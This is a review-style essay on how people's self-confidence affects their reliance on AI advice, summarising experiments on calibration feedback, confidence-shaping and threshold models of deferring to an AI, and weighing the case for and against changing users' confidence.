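# Changing people's self-confidence to improve decisions made with AI: the case for and against

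## How self-confidence affects the use of AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Radiology, lending and pretrial justice all use such systems. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to do a simple version of this task. A worker looks at a blurred photograph and picks one of 16 labels for it, say "dog". An AI system then gives its own label, "cat". The worker knows that the AI is right 85% of the time and that it sometimes mislabels images that people find easy. She can keep "dog" or switch to "cat", but she can't choose any of the other 14 labels.

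Her best choice depends on how likely "dog" is to be right, and she cannot look that up. She only knows how sure she feels. Researchers who study such decisions ask people to express that feeling as a number, which they call self-confidence. It is a person's estimate of how likely their own answer is to be correct, for one case or on average. People tend to keep their answer when their self-confidence is high and take the AI's when it is low, whether or not the estimate is accurate. Some researchers have therefore proposed changing people's self-confidence. Others would instead change the AI, or change who decides what.

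The workers whose choices Almog kept private would have been more accurate, on average, if they had followed the AI more often. Their first answers were right 55% of the time and their final answers 79%. They switched to the AI's answer in 64% of disagreements. No worker was more accurate alone than the AI, and anyone who switched every time would have scored about 85%. Only about a quarter of the group did that well.

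### The judge-advisor procedure and the threshold rule

Most experiments in this field follow the same steps. A participant (the "judge") answers alone and states how confident they are. The AI (the "advisor") then gives its answer, sometimes with a confidence figure, and the participant gives a final answer. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) traces this judge-advisor system to work that Sniezek and Buckley published in 1995, long before anyone applied it to AI. The participant's first answer helps researchers tell whether someone who agrees with the AI followed its advice or would have said the same thing anyway. It also makes the setting a little artificial, because a workplace may well show the AI's recommendation from the start.

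The procedure measures reliance, meaning what a person does with the advice. This can differ from trust, which is what people say about the AI when asked. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, define over-reliance as going along with the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting its answer when it is right. If a worker first answers "dog" and the AI answers "cat", she over-relies if she switches and the blurred animal is a dog, and under-relies if she keeps her answer and it is a cat. Some researchers count only the cases in which the person and the AI began with different answers, which can change the result considerably. The same private group of workers relied on the AI in 30.5% of all rounds, but in 64% of the rounds that began with a disagreement.

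A simple model describes how confidence turns into reliance. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, write it as a threshold rule:

- if self-confidence is above a cut-off τ, the final answer is the person's own;
- otherwise, the final answer is the AI's.

They offer this as a description of behaviour, and τ may differ between people and from day to day. Almog proves that the best cut-off for someone who wants only to be accurate is the AI's own chance of being right. Suppose a worker is 70% sure of "dog" and is right 70% of the time at that level of confidence, while the AI is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent. The worker is right and the AI wrong in 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5% of such cases, and the AI is right and the worker wrong in 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore more than twice as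 likely to have the correct label, so the worker should switch. In general, if p is the worker's confidence and κ is the AI's accuracy, keeping the worker's answer is better when p(1 − κ) > κ(1 − p), which simplifies to p > κ.

The proof assumes that p is her true chance of being right. If she puts it at 90% but is right only 60% of the time, the rule will tell her to keep her answer when an AI that is right 85% of the time disagrees, and following it will make her less accurate. Mahmood and colleagues give the same caution about their own model, because the rule relies on people's beliefs about themselves, and people often overrate or underrate themselves.

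People can also set the cut-off in the wrong place for reasons that have little to do with how they estimate their own skill. Almog told randomly chosen workers that the person evaluating them for further work would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. Those workers switched in 26.2% of rounds, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. Almog models this as a lower cut-off. A worker who expects a penalty for relying on the AI will keep some answers that she thinks are weaker than the AI's. Almog also asked workers which trait they wanted their public feedback to stress. Those who had been told that the feedback would disclose their AI use chose "confidence in your own judgment" more than twice as often as the others. An observer could easily mistake their reluctance to switch for overconfidence, but these workers may have kept answers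 they doubted in order to look confident.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

A person is calibrated when stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual summary of how far someone falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts a person's answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving each band a weight in proportion to its number of answers. In the notation that Ma and colleagues use, with N answers in all and B_m for the answers in band m:

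ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose someone answers twenty questions, saying they are 90% confident on ten and 60% confident on the other ten, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15, where lower is better. Because the formula uses absolute values, someone who was underconfident by the same amount would also score 0.15, so a high ECE doesn't show whether a person is overconfident or underconfident.

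A low ECE can also hide a serious weakness. Take a person who says 60% every single time and is right 60% of the time. The ECE is zero. Yet the number is useless for telling good answers from bad ones, because it never moves. What this person lacks is metacognitive sensitivity: the degree to which confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. (The person in the previous example lacks it as well. Their answers at 90% were right no more often than their answers at 60%.)

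The distinction matters for anyone who hopes that a person and an AI will do better together than either does alone. For example, three people who each get 12 of 20 questions right might work with an AI that is right 70% of the time on both easy and hard questions. All three use the best cut-off, 70%.

| Stated confidence | ECE | What the threshold rule does | Expected joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
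| 60% on all twenty answers | 0 | Takes the AI's answer every time | 70% |
| 90% on ten answers (nine right), 30% on ten (three right) | 0 | Keeps ten answers, takes the AI's on the other ten | 80% |
| 90% on ten answers (nine right), 75% on ten (three right) | 0.225 | Keeps all twenty answers | 60% |

The person in the top row is perfectly calibrated but adds nothing to the AI. They are equally confident in every answer, so the rule can only pick whichever of the two is better on average. The person in the middle row knows which of their answers are weak and hands those to the AI, so the pair does better than either would alone. The person in the bottom row is also less confident in their weak answers, but their confidence is so inflated overall that the rule never acts on the difference. Better calibration would raise that last pair from 60% to 80%, but it would not help the person in the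 top row.

It is also unclear how people would become calibrated by themselves. They would need to learn how their decisions turned out, and in many professions they do not. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) point out that physicians often get no feedback on their diagnoses, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see the results of an investment.

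### Evidence that self-confidence predicts reliance

The idea that self-confidence affects the use of automated help predates current AI. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant in which operators could use automatic controllers or work by hand. As faults came and went, the operators rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. In the second experiment, a time-series model using those two ratings and each operator's standing bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the automatic controllers. A third experiment repeated the result under different faults. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published the work in 1994, and the field is still guided by its view that people hand over control when their trust in the machine exceeds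 their confidence in themselves. The percentages cover trust, self-confidence and personal bias together, so they don't measure how much self-confidence contributes alone.

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, tried to separate people's confidence in themselves from their confidence in AI. They gave 100 people 30 chess puzzles each. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. On every puzzle, the participant chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move, learned how good it was, and then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Partway through, the AI's accuracy changed from 80% to 20%, or the other way round. Chong and colleagues concluded that self-confidence, not confidence in the AI, guided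 the decision to accept or reject a suggestion. They also found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's failures, and so entered a cycle of relying on a system that was performing badly. Because participants gave their ratings after the feedback, the self-confidence ratings measure how good people felt about their chess at that moment, not how sure they were of a particular move.

Studies that measure people's confidence in a particular answer have similar results. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people classify noisy images and mark each first answer as low, medium or high confidence. The more confident people were, the less often they changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Confident people may have been right more often and so had good reason to keep their answers. An exploratory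 analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) addressed this by holding constant whether the AI was right and whether the person's first answer was right. Across 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, higher confidence still went with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (an odds ratio of 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.75). So confidence seems to make people keep their answer even after accounting for whether it is correct, as one would expect if they act on the feeling. However, the sample is small, and the researchers ran the analysis after the fact.

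People can rely on generative AI to different degrees, for example by using half of a suggested text and rewriting the rest. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. Participants could ask an AI for help, and did so for 81% of the events. Those who felt more confident about planning asked less often, and when they did ask, their finished plans resembled the AI's text less. Self-confidence had a strong effect on asking and a reliable but slight effect on resemblance, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each standard deviation of self-confidence. Confidence in the AI also mattered, but in the opposite direction.

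*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 participants chose between answering themselves and letting an AI answer. Unlike in the judge-advisor procedure, they had to choose before seeing what the AI would say. They did this ten times on each of three tasks, for 7,200 decisions in all. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. After each decision, participants saw the correct answer, then restated their self-confidence and their belief about the AI's accuracy, both from 0 to 100.

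Higher self-confidence lowered the odds that a participant would delegate the next question, even after controlling for the participant's belief in the AI's accuracy. A sentence in the paper's introduction contradicts this, but the abstract and the regression results both support it. In the model that includes both measures, the coefficient for self-confidence is −1.54 across the full range of the scale. Ten more points of self-confidence went with about 14% lower odds of delegating, and ten more points of belief in the AI with about 21% higher odds. Without the control for belief, the self-confidence coefficient is closer to zero, at −1.08, probably because people who find a task easy also expect the AI to do well on it, so the two effects partly cancel.

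On the first question of each task, before any feedback, the researchers found no significant effect of self-confidence. They consider their hypothesis only partially supported. A rating given before people have tried a task may be too vague to guide them, and confidence may start to matter as they see which of their answers were right and wrong.

Biswas and colleagues found that belief in the AI had the stronger influence, whereas Chong and colleagues found that self-confidence was the deciding factor. Part of the difference may be explained by whether people choose before or after seeing the answers. A chess player who has already picked a move can compare it with the AI's move. Someone who has to choose between their own answer and the AI's before either exists has little to go on except their general opinion of the AI. If this explanation is right, self-confidence should matter most when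 people have already committed to an answer, as in the judge-advisor procedure.

These findings about self-confidence are all associations, because none of the researchers randomly raised or lowered people's confidence and then measured how they used the advice. Task difficulty is one rival explanation. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that people switched more often on noisier images, which would plausibly also lower confidence. Temperament is another, since people who dislike taking advice may also report high confidence. Using AI advice can also affect confidence, because relying on an AI and seeing the result changes how people rate themselves. The pattern is consistent enough across chess, images, event planning and delegation to make a causal effect of confidence likely. The size of that effect is much less certain, and these studies don't show what would happen if a designer deliberately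 raised or lowered a person's confidence.

### Three views on what to do

Researchers who agree that self-confidence affects how much people rely on AI advice disagree about whether to change it. Ma and colleagues want to calibrate confidence by bringing it closer to people's real accuracy, so that a worker who says 90% but is right 60% of the time learns to say 60%, and then decides for herself whether to take the advice. Takayanagi and colleagues propose shaping confidence by moving it to a targeted level, which need not match the person's accuracy. The two approaches differ for a worker who correctly says 60% but never takes the AI's answer unless her confidence drops below 50%. Calibration would leave her confidence alone, while shaping would lower it below 50% whenever the AI was more likely to be right than she was. A third approach is to leave confidence as it is and change the AI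 or how work is divided. Mahmood and colleagues train the AI to be most accurate on the cases where people feel unsure, because those are the cases where they will take its advice, and Wolczynski and colleagues study an AI that withholds its advice on some decisions. A designer could also give some cases entirely to the AI and the rest to the person, so that nobody has to weigh one answer against the other.

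## The case for matching confidence to accuracy

People who weigh their own answer against an AI's can misjudge either one. Ma and colleagues argue that designers have mostly tried to help people judge the AI, by displaying its confidence, describing the errors it tends to make, or explaining its reasoning. These methods may help with that, but they don't tell people how good their own answer is.

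The same mistake can also have different causes. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may trust the AI too much, or may have had the right answer and doubted it. A warning about the AI's errors might help the first person, but the second needs to learn that their own answers are better than they think. Ma and colleagues think researchers have usually blamed misplaced trust in the AI and overlooked people's misplaced doubt or certainty about their own judgment.

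Supporters also value calibration for its own sake. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) presents it as a skill that people can also use in decisions made without AI. On this view, deciding when to defer to a model is a judgment of probability, so people who are bad at such judgments will also be bad at deciding when to defer.

The last argument is that calibrating people's confidence preserves their autonomy. An earlier system by Ma and colleagues estimated how likely a person was to be right on each case and adapted the interface accordingly. Some users doubted the estimates, and the design nudged users towards particular choices. The researchers say that calibrating confidence avoids this problem, because users learn something about themselves and then choose freely. In behavioural policy terms, they intend it as a boost to the person's skill rather than a nudge towards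 an answer. The designer also doesn't have to decide how confident a user should be, because the user's record of right and wrong answers determines that.

### The confidence-correctness framework

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises many answers, but people decide whether to take advice one case at a time. Ma and colleagues therefore also classify single answers. They divide confidence into high and low and ask whether it fits the result. In a task with two options, any disagreement means that either the person or the AI is right, which gives four situations:

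| The person's first answer | Confidence | Label | Likely outcome when the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Matched | Keeps the right answer |
| Right | Low | Under-confident | Switches to the AI's wrong answer |
| Wrong | High | Over-confident | Keeps the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Low | Matched | Switches to the AI's right answer |

They sort the AI's answers the same way. A wrong answer given with high confidence is mismatched, and so is a right answer given with low confidence. They expect people to do worst when both the person's and the AI's confidence are mismatched, for example when a person doubts their own correct answer and the AI gives a wrong one with high confidence.

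A designer can use the framework to find out where errors come from. Ma and colleagues recommend calibrating the users if most bad decisions follow from mismatches between users' confidence and their accuracy, and fixing the AI's confidence scores first if most follow from mismatches on the AI's side.

However, these labels measure something different from calibration, as the AI in the researchers' own experiments shows. They chose 20 cases for it. On ten, its average confidence was 60% and it got six right. On the other ten, its average confidence was 90% and it got nine right. Its confidence equals its accuracy in both groups, so its ECE is about zero. Yet the framework labels it under-confident on the six right answers it gave with low confidence, and over-confident on the one wrong answer it gave with high confidence. Calibration can't remove these seven mismatches, because the AI is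 already calibrated. It would need either more skill or the metacognitive sensitivity to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The same goes for people, so calibration could prevent only some of the errors that the framework attributes to mismatched confidence.

Ma and colleagues first looked for a link between self-confidence and reliance without trying to change either. They asked 94 online participants to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. Participants judged 20 profiles using the judge-advisor procedure and marked their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. Fifty of them saw the AI's confidence along with its answer, and the other 44 saw only the answer. Seeing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to participants' ECE or accuracy.

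Participants made more errors after disagreements in which their confidence was mismatched. Those with a higher ECE also relied on the AI less well. The rank correlation was 0.40 between ECE and under-reliance, and 0.34 between ECE and over-reliance. (A rank correlation is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.)

The finding about mismatches is to be expected if people act on their confidence at all. Someone who strictly followed their confidence when they disagreed with the AI would decide correctly whenever it matched their accuracy and incorrectly whenever it didn't. The result therefore supports the idea that confidence guides reliance on the AI, but it doesn't show that calibrating people's confidence would improve their decisions.

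Differences in skill could account for part of both correlations, even if confidence had no effect on how anyone used the advice. Ma and colleagues count every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was wrong and as under-reliance if the AI was right, even when the person had chosen the AI's wrong answer before seeing the advice. A participant who is bad at guessing incomes will score worse on both measures. If she is about as confident as everyone else, she'll also have a higher ECE, because her accuracy is lower.

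### Three ways to calibrate people

Ma and colleagues then designed three interventions, drawing on older research into judgment.

In *Think the Opposite*, people argue against their own answer. The idea comes from the "pre-mortem", an exercise in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and ask why. After making a prediction but before stating their confidence, participants say which features of the profile might favour the other answer and, if their prediction is wrong, what the most likely reason is. Someone who guessed a high income because the profile describes a manager might notice that the manager works only 15 hours a week. The questions are meant to counter the habit of looking only for evidence that supports a first impression.

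*Thinking in Bets* asks people to bet money on their answers. Each participant starts with 200 coins, worth $1 in all, and can stake up to ten on each prediction. They win the stake if they are right and lose it if they are wrong. They don't see their balance change, since that would reveal the correct answers. Having money at risk may make people think harder about how sure they are.

But the payment scheme gives participants little reason to be precise. If p is the chance of being right and b is the stake, the expected gain is pb − (1 − p)b, or b(2p − 1). This is positive whenever p is above 50%, and it grows with the stake. A participant who only wants to earn as much as possible should therefore bet all ten coins whether p is 55% or 95%. The most anyone can lose on a single prediction is five cents. Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins were not motivating enough, and they may well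 be right, but larger stakes at the same odds would still not reward people for telling 55% from 95%.

*Calibration Status Feedback* shows people how well their confidence has matched their results. Participants work through 20 practice cases. After each one they see the correct answer and the label "matched", "over-confident" or "under-confident". A row of coloured blocks shows their past labels. A final report gives their accuracy, average confidence and a sentence such as "you tend to be over-confident". It also includes a reliability diagram, which sorts their answers into five bands by confidence and plots the accuracy in each band against the ideal.

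The two parts of this feedback can conflict. Suppose someone says 60% on ten cases and gets six right. The diagram will show that she is perfectly calibrated, but if 60% counts as low confidence, she will also see the label "under-confident" six times. If she responds to the labels by raising her confidence, her calibration will get worse. The diagram also relies on few answers, since 20 answers spread over five bands leave about four in each. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, trainers often need 100 or more answers to estimate how miscalibrated a person is.

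To compare the methods, Ma and colleagues recruited 241 people for the same income task, this time without AI. Everyone made ten practice predictions and then 20 in the main task. A control group of 62 had no intervention. The feedback group did its 20 extra cases between the practice and the main task, and received no feedback during the main task.

| Method | ECE compared with control | Accuracy compared with control | Cost to participants |
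|---|---|---|---|
| Think the Opposite (57 people) | Lower | Higher | More mental effort, a more complex task, and a tendency to like it less |
| Thinking in Bets (67 people) | No significant difference | Higher | No worse experience |
| Calibration Status Feedback (55 people) | Lower | Higher | No worse experience, but 20 extra cases |

None of the methods significantly changed the share of answers that were over-confident or under-confident. The control group, which had the worst calibration, rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the *Think* and *Feedback* groups rated theirs. Ma and colleagues see this as another reason to intervene, since people left alone seem unable to tell that their confidence does not match their accuracy.

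All three methods improved accuracy, which makes the calibration results harder to interpret, because ECE can fall when either confidence or accuracy changes. A person who always says 80% and is right 65% of the time has an ECE of 0.15. If an exercise makes her think harder and she is now right 75% of the time, her ECE falls to 0.05, even though her confidence hasn't changed. Ma and colleagues suggest that the methods made people think more carefully. That is a real benefit, but a person who improves this way hasn't become better at judging her own accuracy.

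### Whether calibrated people use advice better

The third study combined calibration with AI advice. Ma and colleagues chose the feedback method because it had lowered ECE without annoying participants and because they had plenty of past cases with known answers. They randomly assigned 57 of 117 new participants to a feedback session with 20 practice cases, and the other 60 to see a few demonstration cases. Both groups then judged 20 profiles with help from an AI that displayed its confidence and was right on 15 of them.

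The feedback group had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), higher final accuracy and less under-reliance than the other group. When its members disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident, as they should if both are calibrated.

However, the feedback group did not differ significantly in over-reliance, in how often people agreed with the AI, or in how often they switched to its answer. Accuracy after an initial disagreement did not differ significantly either, so the feedback group was not measurably better at choosing between its own answer and the AI's. Ma and colleagues describe this measure as the stricter test because it depends less on how good people are by themselves.

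Going with the more confident side had mixed results. The feedback group made fewer errors than the other group when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but significantly more when it did not. If the 20 cases were put together the same way as before, the AI's confidence matched its correctness on 13, and on six of the other seven the AI was right but had low confidence. In such a case, a person who has learned to go with the more confident side will sometimes keep a wrong answer because the AI's confidence is low. Ma and colleagues reply that a well-calibrated AI's confidence will match its correctness much more often than not, so the benefits should outweigh the harm. They also advise designers to check the AI's calibration before working on the users'.

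A bigger problem is that the feedback group had practised the task. Its members had seen the right answers to 20 income profiles, whereas the other group had seen only a few examples. In the main task, the feedback group's first answers, given before seeing any advice, were right 78% of the time, significantly more often than the other group's. The AI was right 75% of the time. The feedback group changed their minds in 27% of disagreements with the AI, but their final accuracy was not significantly higher than their initial accuracy. So most of their lead over the other group may have existed before the AI gave any advice.

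Practice could also explain the drop in under-reliance, which the researchers define as how often a person's final answer is wrong when the AI is right. Someone who ignores the AI might be right in 70% of cases, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, so her under-reliance is 30%. If practice raises her accuracy to 78%, her under-reliance falls to 22%, even though she still ignores the AI. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on people's independent performance. They attribute the higher final accuracy to a combination of better first answers, better-matched confidence and more rational use of the advice.

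Their experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of calibration. That would take a third group that did the same 20 practice cases and saw the same correct answers, but received no labels and no report on their confidence. If this group did as well as the feedback group, practice alone could explain the gain. If it did worse, the difference would be evidence that calibration itself helped.

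The second study offers some support for the researchers' side. People who argued against their own answers or bet on them became more accurate than the control group, even though they never saw the correct answers. So practice with the correct answers is not the only way these methods can improve first answers. But Ma and colleagues did not test either method with AI advice, so it is unclear whether people who use them would also handle disagreements with the AI better.

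The null results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each participant in the third study saw only five wrong recommendations, which is very few for measuring over-reliance. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a fairly large difference between groups, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on over-reliance.

### People who overrate and underrate themselves

A year earlier, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, had tried to correct people's view of their overall performance rather than their confidence in each answer. They studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate how well they do it. In their experiment, 249 participants answered two batches of six multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning, with advice on each question from an AI that was right on four of every six. After each batch, participants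 estimated how many questions they had got right with the AI's help.

Participants who overestimated their score on the first batch were right 45% of the time. They switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% among people who estimated their score correctly. Participants averaged 57% over the two batches and would have averaged 67% by always following the AI. In that sense, the overconfident participants had the most to gain from estimating their own scores lower.

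Between the two batches, half the participants took a four-question tutorial. It showed them the correct answers and, when they were wrong, explained why the right option was better than theirs. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and took the tutorial, He and colleagues found that the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14.

What happened to their decisions depended on the direction of the original mistake:

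| Tutorial takers who first... | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after disagreement, before | Accuracy after disagreement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimated themselves (50 people) | 46% | 51% | 27% | 41% |
| Underestimated themselves (37 people) | 73% | 55% | 68% | 44% |

The losses in the bottom row met the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues had set to allow for testing several hypotheses, but the improvements in the top row did not. They suggest that the tutorial led people who had underestimated themselves to think they were better than the AI. Another possibility is that these people lost faith in the AI after seeing it get two of the four tutorial questions wrong, a higher error rate than in the main task. However, participants' stated trust in the AI did not change.

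Underrating oneself can plausibly be useful. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, and a worker is right 60% of the time but puts her accuracy at 40%. If she keeps her own answer only when her confidence is above 50%, she will take the AI's advice. Once she learns to put her accuracy at 60%, she will start keeping answers that are worse than the AI's. Knowing her accuracy doesn't improve her decisions, because her low confidence was making up for a cut-off that was too low for so good an AI.

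But the table is poor evidence that this happened, or that the tutorial helped the people in the top row. He and colleagues sorted participants by comparing their estimate with their score on only six questions, and luck strongly affects a score on so few questions. People who had an unlucky first batch were more likely to count as overestimating themselves, and they would tend to do better on the second batch with or without a tutorial. People who had a lucky first batch were more likely to count as underestimating themselves, and they would tend to do worse. This regression to the mean would produce the same pattern of one group rising and the other falling. In the second batch the two groups scored 51% and 55%, both close to the overall average.

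The fall in estimation error has the same weakness, since the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate had been exactly right. The other half of the participants had no tutorial, and the same analysis of their scores would have shown how much of the change was luck. He and colleagues did compare all tutorial takers with everyone else on the second batch, and found no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance. They think one group's gains and the other's losses cancelled out, but the tutorial may also have done little for either group.

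They also report that changes in self-assessment accounted for 59.3% of the improvement in accuracy among those who had overestimated themselves. But they define self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score. Anyone who gets more questions right and keeps the same estimate automatically shows an "improved" self-assessment, so changes in accuracy and self-assessment would be strongly related even if nobody had learned anything about their own ability.

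### Later tests of calibration feedback

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, came closer to repeating the third study by Ma and his co-authors. They used the same income task and feedback method, and picked cases by similar rules. In a first study, 128 people judged 20 profiles and saw the right answer and a confidence label after each. Based on the results, Cau and Spano counted people as well calibrated if their average confidence was within five percentage points of their accuracy. Only 11 people met this standard, while one was underconfident and 116 were overconfident. Average accuracy was about 61%, so confidence could exceed it by a wide margin.

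In a second study, all 159 participants went through the feedback session and received the full report, including an overall verdict on whether they were over-confident. They then judged 20 new profiles. One group of 53 worked alone, another could revise its answers after seeing the AI's, and a third had AI assistance that depended on each person's calibration results.

The group that worked alone did not improve. Its accuracy was 62.3% during the feedback session and 60.4% afterwards, and its ECE was 0.19 both times. The feedback session classed 42 of the group's 53 members as over-confident, and 44 were over-confident in the later task, so knowing about their over-confidence did not reduce it over the next 20 cases.

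Once the second group had the AI's help, its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.3% and its ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.09. But Cau and Spano doubt that these people had learned to judge themselves. The group's ECE was 0.16 when they first answered and dropped to 0.09 only after they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Among those who had been over-confident in the feedback session, 88% of final answers agreed with the AI, and when the AI was wrong, their final answers were wrong 86% of the time. They seem to have copied the AI's answers and its confidence, and because the AI was well calibrated, they looked well calibrated too.

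These results don't prove that the feedback was useless. Every participant received it, so there is no comparison group. The "before" figures also come from the 20-case session in which people were already getting answers and labels, so some may have improved during it.

Still, after much the same feedback, Ma's participants in the earlier experiment were right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, while Cau and Spano's were right about 60% of the time without an AI. The choice of cases may explain part of the difference. Cau and Spano used equal numbers of people with incomes above and below $50,000, whereas Ma and colleagues tried to reflect the make-up of the dataset. If most of Ma's profiles fell on one side of the line, practice with answers would have taught people which way to guess when they were unsure. Balanced cases would not have taught them this. This is speculation, but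 it would explain why practice had a large effect in one experiment and none in the other.

Work from 2026 suggests that calibration can improve, though perhaps not through feedback on right and wrong answers. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely pictures of white blood cells were to show signs of cancer. They first judged 100 pictures, learning the correct answer after each one, then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally judged 120 pictures alone. The AI was the same for everyone, but one group saw only its verdicts, a second saw well-calibrated and therefore very confident probabilities, and a third saw cautious probabilities that understated how good it was.

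Only the third group became better calibrated. Its average ECE fell by 0.046, mainly because its members gave fewer extreme answers. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. A difference in skill therefore does not explain the improvement in calibration, which the income experiments could not show. The other two groups had seen just as many correct answers and stayed about as overconfident as before. The researchers also cite earlier work in which neither feedback on outcomes nor payment schemes that reward honest probabilities improved people's calibration.

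The experiment has two limits as evidence for matching confidence to accuracy. Its final test involved no AI, so nobody had to decide whether to take advice. People also seem mostly to have lowered their confidence in strong and weak answers alike, with little sign that they got better at telling them apart.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a larger experiment with 704 people in five conditions, some of which combined an AI assistant with metacognitive feedback (feedback meant to help people monitor their own thinking). According to the paper's title, this feedback led people to hand over less of their thinking to the assistant. But the conditions did not differ significantly in how well people predicted their final test score, or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Such feedback may therefore change how people use an AI without making them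 better at judging their own performance.

Evidence that calibrated people gain more from AI comes mainly from comparing individuals. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, describes an earlier image-classification experiment in which, among people of equal ability, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy benefited more from AI. He then analyzes data from 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. When he holds calibration constant, radiologists who were less accurate alone improve more with the AI, and this link is stronger than when he leaves calibration out. Studies therefore need to measure ability and calibration separately, which the correlations in Ma's first study did not do. But people who are naturally well calibrated may also differ in other ways, such as being more careful, so these comparisons can't show whether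 training people to be calibrated would give them the same advantage.

### How defenders answer the mixed results

Defenders can accept that practice explains part of the gain and still recommend the method. Ma and colleagues count the improvement in first answers as a benefit and suggest using calibration as training. An employer who wants better decisions may not care whether staff improved because they know themselves better or because they know the task better, but the difference matters when choosing what to pay for. If the improvement comes from seeing the correct answers, ordinary training would be simpler because it wouldn't require confidence ratings.

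They also argue that their methods were too weak to test the idea fully. The feedback lowered ECE but did not significantly reduce the share of over-confident answers, so most of the supposed cause of bad reliance remained when they measured the effect. This is a fair point about one experiment, but it becomes less convincing as more methods fail to change people's confidence, and Cau and Spano found no improvement in people working alone. Where researchers have managed to change calibration, as with the cautious AI, they have not yet measured the effect on reliance.

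A third answer is that calibration was never supposed to be enough. Ma and colleagues list expertise, knowledge of AI and general trust in it among the other things that affect reliance. They propose teaching people where the AI tends to fail, and calibrating how people read the AI's confidence as well as their own. Colombatto and colleagues similarly describe self-confidence as a promising but little-explored target, and calibration as insufficient by itself. They also found that confidence was less closely related to accuracy among people who asked generative AI for advice. This suggests that using the AI can undo some of the self-knowledge that a calibration session provides, so the benefit of a single session before the work starts may not last.

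Other researchers would fit the method to the person. He and colleagues recommend tutorials that show people both their own and the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and they warn against giving everyone a tutorial designed for overconfident people. Ma and colleagues would reserve *Think the Opposite* for important decisions and for people who enjoy effortful thinking, because it is slow and tiring. Feedback needs past cases with known answers, so it can't be used in many of the professions where people are poorly calibrated because they rarely learn how their decisions turned out.

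Cau and Spano also propose following the feedback with nudges. During the task, an interface could remind users that they tend to be over-confident, or suggest that they change their stated confidence by a certain percentage. This might well work better than a report that people read once and forget. But nudges weaken the argument from autonomy, which rested on giving users accurate feedback and then leaving them alone. A suggested correction based on the user's own record is still calibration, but the designer now supplies the number in each case, and could just as easily supply an inaccurate one that leads to better decisions.

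## The case for moving confidence to a chosen level

Takayanagi and colleagues defend designing for whatever level of self-confidence leads a person to take the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, even if that level is far above or below the person's true accuracy.

They present this as a gap in earlier work, because even researchers who studied users' self-confidence often treated it as fixed.

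### Why calibration may not be enough

Calibration makes people's confidence accurate, but they can still act on it badly. Suppose a loan officer predicts whether applicants will repay. She is right 70% of the time and knows it. The AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of habit, she keeps her own answer whenever she is more than 60% sure. Over 200 applications, she and the AI will disagree on about 72. She will keep her answer each time and be wrong on about 51. Calibration can't help her, because she is already calibrated. If a designer lowered her confidence to 55%, she would take the AI's answer on all 72 and be wrong on about 21.

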